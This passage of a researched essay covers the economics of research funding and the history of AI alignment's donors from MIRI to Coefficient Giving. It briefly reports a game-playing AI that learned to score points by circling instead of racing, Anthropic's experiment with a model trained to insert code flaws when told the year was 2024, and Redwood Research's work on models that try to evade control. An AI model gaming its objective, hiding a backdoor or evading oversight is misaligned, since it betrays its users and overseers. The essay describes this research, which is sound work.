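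*Where we have been*, the foundation's own account, reports that 89% of grantees' articles comply with its requirement to appear in PubMed Central, a free archive. The figure predates the preprint rule, and there is no comparison with similar researchers who had other funders. Other organisations were making similar changes. The Wellcome Trust had launched an open publishing platform before Gates did, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative already had a preprint policy. The foundation found that its rules changed researchers' behaviour more than publishers'. Some journals responded by making authors pay for open access or by forbidding them to share accepted manuscripts.

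Preprints let other scientists criticise a study before a journal's few reviewers decide whether it should be published, but they also let mistaken medical claims circulate sooner. The foundation's preprint server, VeriXiv, runs technical and ethical checks before posting a paper. These may catch a missing ethics approval, but they don't replace expert review.

These rules have made Gates-funded research easier to access, and the foundation's funding of IHME gave WHO's statistics a competitor, which exposed how uncertain the figures for adult malaria deaths were. But checking the work takes more than access to the article. Only people with the data can rerun a disease model, and IHME's closed datasets kept that group small. Reviewing a malaria proposal takes a specialist with no stake in the result, and large consortia probably left fewer of them. If WHO and IHME do combine their estimates,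 there will also be no second set of figures to reveal a mistake.

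## What economists have measured about funding and research direction

Histories of Rockefeller, Ford or Gates funding show that researchers changed course after receiving it, but seldom show what the same people would have done without it. Economists have tried to measure the effect of funding by comparing scientists who had different funding offers, and by giving the same proposals to different reviewers. Most of their evidence comes from American biomedicine. The NIH publishes detailed records of its grants, and the National Library of Medicine tags biomedical papers with standard keywords, which helps economists estimate how similar two projects are.

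### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Most NIH grants fund projects that scientists came up with themselves, but the agency also sets money aside for topics it chooses, through "requests for applications". Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a different topic. Myers treated each of roughly 140,000 scientists as a possible applicant to every call, which gave 20.2 million scientist-call pairs. Scientists applied in about 1 in 1,800 of these pairs. To measure how similar each call was to a scientist's past work, an algorithm compared the call's text with the scientist's earlier papers, giving extra weight to rare terms that both used. Myers then estimated how much greater similarity and more money each raised the chance of an application. Comparing the two effects shows how much extra money makes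 up for a given drop in similarity.

A scientist needed about four times the expected funding to choose a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work, which is a small change of topic. In one of Myers's examples, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be unusually similar to that work, while testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about as similar as most scientists' next projects are. The virologist would want roughly four times as much money to choose the HIV-like virus over dengue. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

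Economists call this obstacle a switching cost, meaning whatever a person gives up by changing course. For a biologist, it can include years of specialised knowledge and laboratory equipment, single pieces of which often cost more than $100,000. It also includes work they enjoy and ties to the colleagues who do it.

The main weakness of Myers's estimate is that the NIH did not choose its topics at random. Its staff told Myers that they often used calls for applications to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. Scientists may have avoided some of those topics for reasons other than distance from their own work, in which case the estimate mixes the cost of switching with dislike of the topic. The estimate also comes from applications, so it leaves out scientists who moved towards a topic without applying for the money.

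### Converts and newcomers

To see what a fourfold switching cost would mean for a funder, suppose an ordinary grant pays $500,000 a year and one applicant in five wins, so applying is worth $100,000 a year on average. A call one standard deviation away would have to be worth $400,000 a year to an established scientist. The funder could offer $2 million a year at the same odds, or keep the grant size and let four applicants in five win. With a budget of $4 million a year, it could fund only two projects at the larger size, instead of eight. If it improved the odds instead, it could still fund eight, but it would choose them from ten applicants rather than forty.

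A doctoral student with no laboratory or reputation in another topic gives up much less than an established scientist by entering a new field, and might do so on ordinary funding terms. New money may therefore change a field more through newcomers than through scientists who switch topics, although it will take longer because newcomers need training. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of Myers's paper, also stresses how costly it is to redirect scientists once their careers have begun. The cheapest to redirect will be those whose work is already very close to the new topic. According to the same summary, being among the 1% of scientists closest to a funding call had about 100 times as much effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th percentile.

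The NIH's targeted calls didn't bring in many new people. In Myers's data on grant applications, "new investigators" made up about 20% of applicants to targeted calls and 26% of applicants to open competitions, perhaps because a call for a specific project suits a laboratory that is ready to start. Myers did not compare newcomers with scientists who switched topics. A funder that wants newcomers probably has to pay for fellowships and first jobs, as the Rockefeller and Sloan foundations did. Targeted calls can still be good value, since Myers found that the productivity of the scientists they attracted might more than make up for the extra cost.

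### Scientists who stand to lose money

Changing topic looks more attractive when keeping the old one has become risky. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) studied American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China before relations between the two countries worsened. Once relations worsened, these scientists had more trouble winning grants and were more likely to change topic than scientists without such ties. Those who kept their old topics lost more funding than comparable scientists without Chinese collaborators. Among scientists who changed topic, the two groups' federal funding did not differ significantly. But the scientists who switched may have been more adaptable or better connected, so changing topic may not be what protected their funding.

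The result is compatible with Myers's because researchers' choices depend on the value of a new topic compared with their current one. A funder that already supports most of a field could probably redirect it more cheaply by withdrawing money from one approach than by offering larger grants for another.

Funders can affect even researchers who take none of their money. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examined economists' working papers after the US government discouraged certain terms about gender, race and the environment in federal grant documents. Economists used fewer of these terms, even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. The rule did not apply to working papers, so the study interprets the change as self-censorship, though some universities may have told their staff to be careful. The study measured vocabulary and did not separately count papers on these topics, so some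 economists may have continued the same research in different words.

### Long awards that tolerate failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third, and it worked. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

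*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding biomedical research. The standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a project with planned results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large non-profit, instead chooses people, usually for five years at first, and lets them change direction. It renews most of them at least once, and those it drops get two more years of money while they look for other support. The paper also tested whether HHMI was as forgiving as it claimed, and found that a scientist's recent achievements helped to predict renewal at the second review but not at the first.

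"Incentives and Creativity" (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended mainly on the National Institutes of Health. The study dropped people who had no close match in the other group, and gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI scientists in earlier publications, funding and other characteristics. It then compared how much each group's output changed.

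Judging by the comparison group, HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 97% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The gap appeared only four or five years after appointment, so a funder that judged the programme at three years would have seen no difference. The scientists also changed what they worked on. Their keywords before and after appointment overlapped about 10% less than the comparison group's did, and they used newer keywords.

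Azoulay and colleagues also found 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before, and took them as a sign of greater risk-taking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if total output rose by 39%, flops stayed at about the same share of all papers. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different methods. The number of top papers rose much more than total output.

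A larger problem is that HHMI's judges looked for promise and may have picked people who were about to branch out anyway. The institute's research budgets were also generous, and its scientists published no more papers per dollar than those with NIH money. The study is therefore better evidence for the combination of talent, money, time and freedom than for any one of them. Azoulay and colleagues add that nobody knows how well the scheme would work for scientists with less exceptional records.

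### How reviewers mark novel proposals

The most careful experiment on reviewers took place at an American medical school that was giving out small grants for research on hormone-related diseases. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's researchers to score 150 short proposals from 1 to 10. Each reviewer received 15 proposals at random, without the applicants' names. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature.

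Moving from the least to the most novel proposal was associated with a score 2.67 points lower, compared with an average score of 5.7. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among fairly conventional proposals, slightly more novel ones scored higher.

Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random, but they could not vary a proposal's novelty alone. They adjusted for each proposal's subject and length and its author's record, which limited this part of the analysis to 689 of the 2,130 marks. They also had no independent measure of the proposals' quality, and some very novel ideas may have deserved low marks.

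The random assignment gives firmer evidence about who should review. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists see more of the problems. When they ranked the 150 proposals by the closest experts' scores and again by all the reviewers' scores, the average proposal moved about 32 places, compared with about 50 for two unrelated rankings. Some of the movement is noise in individual scores, but a funder that replaces specialists with generalists should expect to fund a noticeably different set of proposals.

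Later work has revised the finding about novelty. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied which grants the NIH renewed, using 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015. They separated novelty from risk, which they measured in four ways, such as whether a grant produced both great successes and failures or took a scientist away from earlier work. The NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth, depending on the measure, but it renewed novel grants more often than less novel ones.

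The two results can both be true. Azoulay and Greenblatt could study only grants that had already won funding once, so their data left out proposals that reviewers rejected for being too unusual. Public records also don't distinguish a scientist whose renewal failed from one who never applied. A lower renewal rate for risky grants is not necessarily a mistake, since panels ought to stop some failing projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty is too large, partly because the risky grants that did win renewal were cited in patents more often than the safe ones.

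Two experiments suggest where such a penalty might arise. *Peer review* (2022) gave reviewers mock comments on proposals and found that a proposal's risks predicted the reviewers' marks better than its strengths did. Agencies usually average reviewers' marks, which hurts a proposal that some reviewers love and others dislike. In *Choose Your Moments* (Carson and colleagues, 2023), biomedical researchers who were asked to choose between proposals themselves tended to favour the ones that divided reviewers. Averaging may therefore lead to more conservative choices than reviewers would make themselves.

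### Partial lotteries

Some funders have tried to limit the effect of reviewers' caution by using partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation let a jury pick its favourites and then drew more winners from the other proposals that had passed. The British Academy began a trial with its small grants in 2022.

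Suppose a funder can afford 20 of 100 proposals and draws them at random from the 40 that reviewers ranked highest. A proposal ranked 30th, which would otherwise have been rejected, now has a 50% chance of funding. One ranked 45th because reviewers found it too strange still gets nothing, and a bold proposal ranked 10th goes from certain funding to a 50% chance. A partial lottery therefore helps more against mild conservatism among reviewers than against the heavy penalty that Boudreau and colleagues found for the most novel fifth of proposals.

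Drawing lots among all applicants would throw away the useful information in review scores. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that funded projects with review scores one standard deviation worse received about 15% fewer citations, after accounting for the scientist's record. Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2016 and found that within the top fifth, scores were poor predictors of which projects would do better. If that is right, reviewers can separate strong proposals from weak ones but can't reliably rank the strong ones, so a partial lottery, held only among the strong proposals, would be suitable. But both studies measured success by citations and publications, which may undervalue unusual work.

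Published results from funding lotteries so far cover applicants more than research. In a survey of 126 applicants for the New Zealand grants, 63% accepted the lottery and 25% opposed it, but most said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. The more important question, whether the lottery led them to propose bolder ideas, is still open.

Lotteries could also show what a grant itself changes, which most of this research has trouble establishing. Winners and losers of a draw differ only by luck, so researchers could compare their later work to measure the grant's effect. The NIH could learn a great deal this way, but Myers (2023), in *Experimentation at NIH*, found that it had yet to embrace experiments on its own methods. Azoulay (2023), in a companion paper for Brookings, proposed four randomised trials aimed at reducing the penalty on risk.

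### Private money

Foundations are harder to study than the NIH because they publish less. *Mapping philanthropic support of science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2024) used American tax forms from 2010 to 2019 to trace 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, that involved universities and research institutions. The 200 largest funders gave 66% of the money.

Shekhtman and colleagues compared the actual pattern of grants with one that matched funders and recipients at random but kept each organisation's number of grants the same. About 35% of grants stayed in the funder's home state, compared with 5% in the random pattern. Funding relationships also tended to last. After one year, 69% continued, and those that had lasted seven years had a nearly 90% chance of lasting another year. Two funders that shared one recipient were far more likely to share a second than random matching would predict.

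This could reflect crowding in, but funders with similar tastes would also choose the same institutions without influencing each other. The data show which organisation received each grant but include little information about the grant's topic. They also include money for buildings and teaching, and only 30% to 40% of donations to universities are specifically for research. So the study can't show whether private funders changed anyone's research agenda.

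It is also unclear whether private money brings in more public money. Institutions that received more from philanthropists also received more from the National Science Foundation, but strong universities attract both. Philanthropists did not reliably make up for government cuts. Arizona and Louisiana both cut their support for higher education. Donations to university-linked non-profits grew in Arizona, where the economy was booming, but donations to Louisiana State University's foundation stayed flat.

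Lobbying offers better evidence of a link. Myers cites a 2015 study by Hegde and Sampat, who found that lobbying by disease groups helped determine which diseases Congress asked the NIH to study, and that those diseases often became the focus of targeted grants. But the lobbyists tended to work on diseases that did more harm and offered better scientific opportunities, so some of that money would probably have gone to those diseases without the lobbying.

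### From biomedicine to a small field

The fourfold figure should not be applied to other fields. Researchers who need only a computer or a blackboard have no expensive equipment to abandon, so switching topics should be easier for them. Specialised knowledge and personal taste would still hold them back. A mathematician who has spent ten years on one kind of proof has a lot to lose by starting on another.

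Myers also assumed that one scientist's decision has no effect on anyone else's. That assumption is reasonable with 140,000 potential applicants but not with 60. If three senior people in a small field move to a new topic, their students may follow, and the old topic loses some of its few reviewers. Funding could then shift the field further than the sum of individual decisions would suggest.

The findings about reviewers have some support outside biomedicine. In *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), 354 people assessed 101 designs for a NASA robot arm, and their judgements depended on whether their expertise spanned several technical domains. But Boudreau and colleagues could measure novelty only because biomedicine has a settled vocabulary and a literature of millions of papers. In a ten-year-old field, nearly every proposal would count as novel by that measure, and few people would know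 enough to judge which were also good.

Long awards to individuals transfer least well to young fields. HHMI's judges could look for a major paper that a candidate had published without a former supervisor, and the NIH had often already tested the candidate's ability to run a laboratory. Few people in a young field have such records, so a funder would have to choose people much earlier, based on promise, and should probably expect more of its choices to fail than HHMI did.

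## AI alignment and its first large donors, 2005–2024

AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, was still a young field when large donors began funding it. The work is hard because designers can usually specify only a rough stand-in for what they want. In 2016, for example, the AI company OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Alignment researchers worry about what a far more capable system would do with a similarly flawed goal. Many of them call the field "AI safety", a broader term that also covers accidents and misuse.

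### Two ways of working

The field began with a few small institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and for years it mainly publicised the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) dates the field's rapid growth from then.

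In 2013 MIRI changed its name and turned to technical research, mostly in agent foundations. This is mathematical and conceptual work on idealised agents, and it depends little on current AI models. One problem MIRI studied was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. The billionth digit of π is fixed, for example, but someone who hasn't calculated it should think a 5 as likely as a 3. MIRI expected any advanced AI to face the same difficulty when reasoning about complicated programs, including its own code.

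Empirical alignment instead relies on experiments with existing AI models. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, another AI company, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking which looked better, about 900 times. Interpretability, the study of how a trained model's internal workings produce its outputs, is also largely experimental.

Private donors who already shared MIRI's concerns paid for most of its early work. Its income in 2015 was only $1.6 million, and a single gift of $300,000 was large enough for MIRI (2016) to announce. These donors were in effect specialist funders, and MIRI did not have to convince a panel of computer scientists.

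### The grants of 2015

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit then run by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk responded by donating $10 million. The institute invited proposals and received nearly 300. That July it chose 37 teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

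The winners included a MIRI project, three projects on having AI systems learn human preferences from observed behaviour, and studies of autonomous weapons and the economics of AI. One of the programme's funders would have liked more work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which was already transforming AI research. Many projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. Open Philanthropy, which added $1.186 million to the programme, suspected that such small budgets had put off some strong applicants from leading institutions.

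Eighteen months later, Open Philanthropy was more worried about relabelling, in which some proposals nominally addressed safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It also thought that eight grants to people in its own circle, the effective altruism movement, had paid for projects likely to happen regardless. (Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.) But it counted 13 projects that looked either valuable for the field's growth or promising enough that it might have funded them itself.

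The programme may also have attracted public money to the field. The computer scientist Stuart Russell persuaded the National Science Foundation to put similar language into one of its calls for proposals, after an official there contacted him partly because of the open letter. However, the letter, which came before Musk's donation, contributed more to this than the grants did.

### A generalist with sympathetic judges

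Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was a generalist funder that supported work on global health, farm animals and scientific research as well as AI, but the staff who handled its AI grants took AI's risks as seriously as the field did. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had published a critique of MIRI in 2012. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that his views had changed on the importance of AI risk, the promise of the effective altruism community, and how much weight to give metrics and feedback loops when judging an idea.

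Open Philanthropy shared MIRI's premises about why the work mattered and was willing to support projects without quick, measurable results. It still had great difficulty judging whether MIRI's research was good.

### The review of MIRI

In 2016 MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Four were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the fifth was about how a system could reason reliably about computations like its own. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured results by newer staff, to show what an additional researcher might contribute.

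Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all worked on machine learning. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews. MIRI presented the remaining result, on "logical induction", in person because it was not yet written up. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

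Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper on self-reference in theorem-proving software impressed its outside reviewer. The staff compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

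Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. Its reasons for giving anything included its uncertainty, MIRI's early work in describing the problem, and the value of having some people think differently from everyone else. It also noted that MIRI was less likely than most groups to find money from traditional sources.

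The outside reviewers knew computer science, but most did not know alignment, and several doubted the papers' research questions as much as their results. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) published most of their comments. One reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers were "smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. Boudreau and colleagues found the opposite pattern in medicine, where the reviewers closest to a topic were the harshest. Christiano had also collaborated with MIRI, which may help explain the difference.

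MIRI accepted most of the criticism. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, its director, Soares (2016), agreed that two of the papers were not compelling alone. One presented a method for assigning probabilities that respected logical relations, so that the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true never add up to more than 100%. The other presented a method that learned from patterns, such as the even spread of digits in π. The simple versions of these methods were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them had led to logical induction, which Soares considered much more important. Before the review, he had estimated an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call one of the papers good, and a 20% chance for the other.

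Soares also thought MIRI could contribute most by choosing questions that suited no existing branch of computer science. That strategy is reasonable for a small institute, but it almost guarantees a shortage of qualified reviewers. He traced the deeper disagreement to two beliefs that reviewing individual papers could not have settled. He thought it would be very hard to align an advanced system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

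In a further review a year later, an outstanding machine learning researcher who was interested in safety wrote very favourably about logical induction. This led Open Philanthropy (2017) to give MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now thought the research had a better-supported chance of proving extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Good Ventures lists a further award of $2,652,500 over two years.

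The most careful review of the period did not cut off funding for the work its reviewers disliked, but it showed how much can depend on a single reader when few people are qualified to judge. Private donors could also choose to support such work. *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* explains why one donor, who somewhat agreed with Open Philanthropy's review, still decided to give for the first time, partly because the distribution of work in AI safety had shifted.

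### OpenAI and the advisers

In March 2017, six months after the first MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit that worked mostly on making AI more capable. According to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. An estimate from a month earlier put the whole field's 2017 spending at about $9 million.

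Open Philanthropy (2017) said it was mainly paying for a partnership with OpenAI, in which Karnofsky would join the board, help oversee safety and governance work, and encourage alignment research. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, a leading laboratory would have far more influence than any organisation devoted only to reducing risk. Hoffman argued that the deal mainly gave both sides social validation.

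Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, by then both researchers at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Amodei and Christiano were also two of the four advisers who had reviewed MIRI. These ties show how few people were shaping the funder's idea of good alignment research. Arata Kochi described a similar problem in malaria research, where too few experts had no stake in one another's work. The ties don't explain the verdict on MIRI, because the outside professors had also been unimpressed and Christiano had been MIRI's best advocate among the advisers. In 2021 Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic, which became a centre of empirical alignment.

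### The FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, the field had a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund. It launched that February with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund's chief executive was Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI.

The new FTX Future Fund worked much faster. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. By the summer of 2022, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The grants included $1.5 million for alignment theory in Cornell's mathematics department and more than 20 small awards to students, mostly in AI safety. An open call drew over 1,700 applications, but most of the interesting ones came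 from people already in the fund's areas or in effective altruism. Like the NIH's targeted calls, it attracted fewer newcomers than its organisers had hoped.

Regranting made the fund less dependent on any one reviewer's taste, and the Cornell grant shows that theoretical work could still get funded in 2022. But the fund depended on one fortune. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants (Fortune, 2022). Some recipients had to return money.

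### Good Ventures narrows its giving

After FTX collapsed, the field again relied heavily on Good Ventures. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and would not expand into new causes by default. It had taken on more subjects than its leaders could engage with properly, and wanted to concentrate on those they felt "more bought in" to. Good Ventures made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

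Good Ventures did not publish a list, but the categories that came up in public discussion included the possible moral status of digital minds, the welfare of invertebrates and wild animals, and some projects connected with the rationalist community. That community is a network of people interested in reasoning and AI, and it overlaps heavily with MIRI's supporters. Moskovitz wrote that each unusual grant used up energy, attention and political influence as well as money, and that he could not evaluate everyone in the community himself. He hoped other donors would take over.

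Good Ventures did not withdraw from alignment, and said it generally planned to keep increasing its grants in existing areas. But the episode shows that a project has to be acceptable to the donor as well as to the specialist who recommends it. Open Philanthropy called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk and began working more with other donors. Berger (2025) adds in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it did so partly because Good Ventures was nearing the rate of spending its founders had planned. By 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding some of the work it had ruled out, including work on digital minds, and Open Philanthropy had renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

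### Counting the turn to experiments

A dataset posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, meant to cover the field's whole history, lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an institute, a major paper or a grant. One category, "foundations and strategy", includes agent foundations, forecasting and broad thinking about humanity's future. Its share of events falls from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share for technical safety research rises to about 60%.

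The percentages rest on very small numbers. The older kind of work accounted for six of the nine events in the first period (67%) and about five of roughly 90 in the last (6%). Its share fell because the total grew, while its own count hardly changed, so on these figures it was not displaced.

The compiler also warns that the number of events reflects how much was recorded rather than how much work took place, and that recent years were covered in far more detail. The list has no papers or grants before 2013, so its earliest entries are all foundings of organisations. A theorist who published steadily from 2005 to 2012 would not appear in it. The direction of the change is believable because other evidence supports it, but the list does not reliably measure its size.

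### Funding or language models?

One explanation for the change is that donors preferred experiments. Open Philanthropy already did in 2016, when it wrote that safety research was probably most effective "when closely coupled with cutting-edge machine learning research". It told MIRI that a later renewal would probably need a case that was easier to evaluate, impressive results from a new machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. This preference can't have been a reaction to GPT-3, the first language model that could do a wide range of tasks from a few examples, because GPT-3 did not appear until 2020.

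The rival explanation is that language models gave researchers something to experiment on. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment was impossible in 2015, whatever the funding, because no model could follow the instructions.

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI rose after the poor review, and MIRI's budget grew from about $2 million in 2016 to a reported $7.5 million in a later year. These increases are evidence against the idea that donors caused the turn by cutting funding for agent foundations. In the LessWrong dataset, agent foundations also received more grant money than expected from its number of papers, but this comparison probably exaggerates donors' generosity because theorists often publish on forums, which the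 paper count omits.

By contrast, the dataset lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, yet a keyword search finds 34 papers in 2020 and 657 in 2025. Grants of that size can't explain such growth. But the grant total leaves out what AI companies spent on salaries and computing. Companies were among the largest employers of interpretability researchers, so their spending may have mattered a great deal.

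The loss of the FTX Future Fund is another rough test. Safety papers rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023, the year after the fund collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. The field's growth evidently did not depend on that one donor, although some of those papers would have been under way before the collapse.

The case for funding as the explanation is stronger for the years before 2020 and for work outside companies. Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in 2021, studies how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to evade control. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million that year and $10.7 million the next. Redwood needed language models to experiment on, but it also needed a donor, because it was not selling a product. The two explanations overlap a little, because Open Philanthropy had also helped finance OpenAI's early research, though its $10 million a year was a small part of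 what language models eventually cost.

Most of the growth in alignment experiments since 2020 is due to language models, but donors helped decide who could run experiments outside AI companies and made the experimental approach respectable sooner. The field had also begun turning to machine learning before language models or large grants could explain the change. MIRI announced a machine learning agenda in May 2016, four months before its first Open Philanthropy grant, and Open Philanthropy chose advisers who were already machine learning researchers.

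A test of displacement would require tracking how many of the early theorists switched to experiments, and nobody seems to have done this. The largest known loss to agent foundations came in 2024, when MIRI moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, given how quickly AI was advancing.

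## Governments, science foundations and AI fortunes fund alignment, 2023–2026

After FTX collapsed in late 2022, alignment research outside the AI companies depended heavily on Good Ventures. By the end of 2026, government agencies, a science foundation and the owners of two very valuable AI companies had funded the field or promised money that might reach it. The promises are worth several hundred times what researchers have received so far, and most of the philanthropic money they receive still comes through the organisation that advises Good Ventures.

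### Public agencies and a science foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened its $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 and announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, that autumn. The NSF wanted ways to show with high confidence that a system that learns from data will behave safely in untested conditions. Applicants could propose, for example, methods for monitoring a system after release or inspecting the internal logic of a trained model. The NSF is among the most generalist of funders, and it chose projects through its usual peer review. But Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the programme, so the field's existing donors had helped bring the NSF in.

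Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) works more like Warren Weaver's division at the Rockefeller Foundation. It hires programme directors who each set a goal and choose projects to reach it. David Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI, had a planned budget of £59 million. In his original plan, people would describe part of the world, such as an electricity grid, in mathematical language and specify which outcomes were unacceptable. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid, along with a proof that it avoided those outcomes, and a much simpler program would check the proof. People would then need to trust the description and the checker, but not the AI. Although ARIA supports many sciences, on this subject it relied on one person with a definite theory of what would work.

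The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, spreads its grants more widely. Its first round supported 60 projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the total at more than £27 million, or about $36 million, with typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million and optional access to computing power. The subjects include computational complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. The institute is part of a government department that covers all of science and technology, but it focuses on serious risks from AI, so it is more like a specialist funder inside a generalist one.

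Those subjects should make it easier to recruit established academics. Myers's work on biomedical grants suggests that scientists want much more money to move far from what they know, but a complexity theorist can work on alignment without giving up complexity theory. However, the subjects also make relabelling easier, because applicants can add a paragraph about AI to a proposal for work they already meant to do. The institute's expert reviewers have to distinguish these proposals from real alignment research.

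In 2025, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects. It is a generalist because it mainly supports academic research in several sciences and because the people it usually has to satisfy are university scientists. It spends more of its AI money on making the technology useful than on making it safe.

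These four programmes total roughly $145 million over several years. The sum can't simply be added to other funders' totals, because funders often pay for the same things. For instance, OpenAI supplied $7.5 million of the Alignment Project's money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by an AI industry group among the supporters of a single research non-profit.

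### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a much larger funder in this field than all four. Its technical safety team made about $40 million in grants in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses a wider count that includes security and the training of new researchers. On that count, commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

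Coefficient is still a generalist funder whose AI staff share most of the field's premises. In 2026 it also committed $1 billion to global health (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

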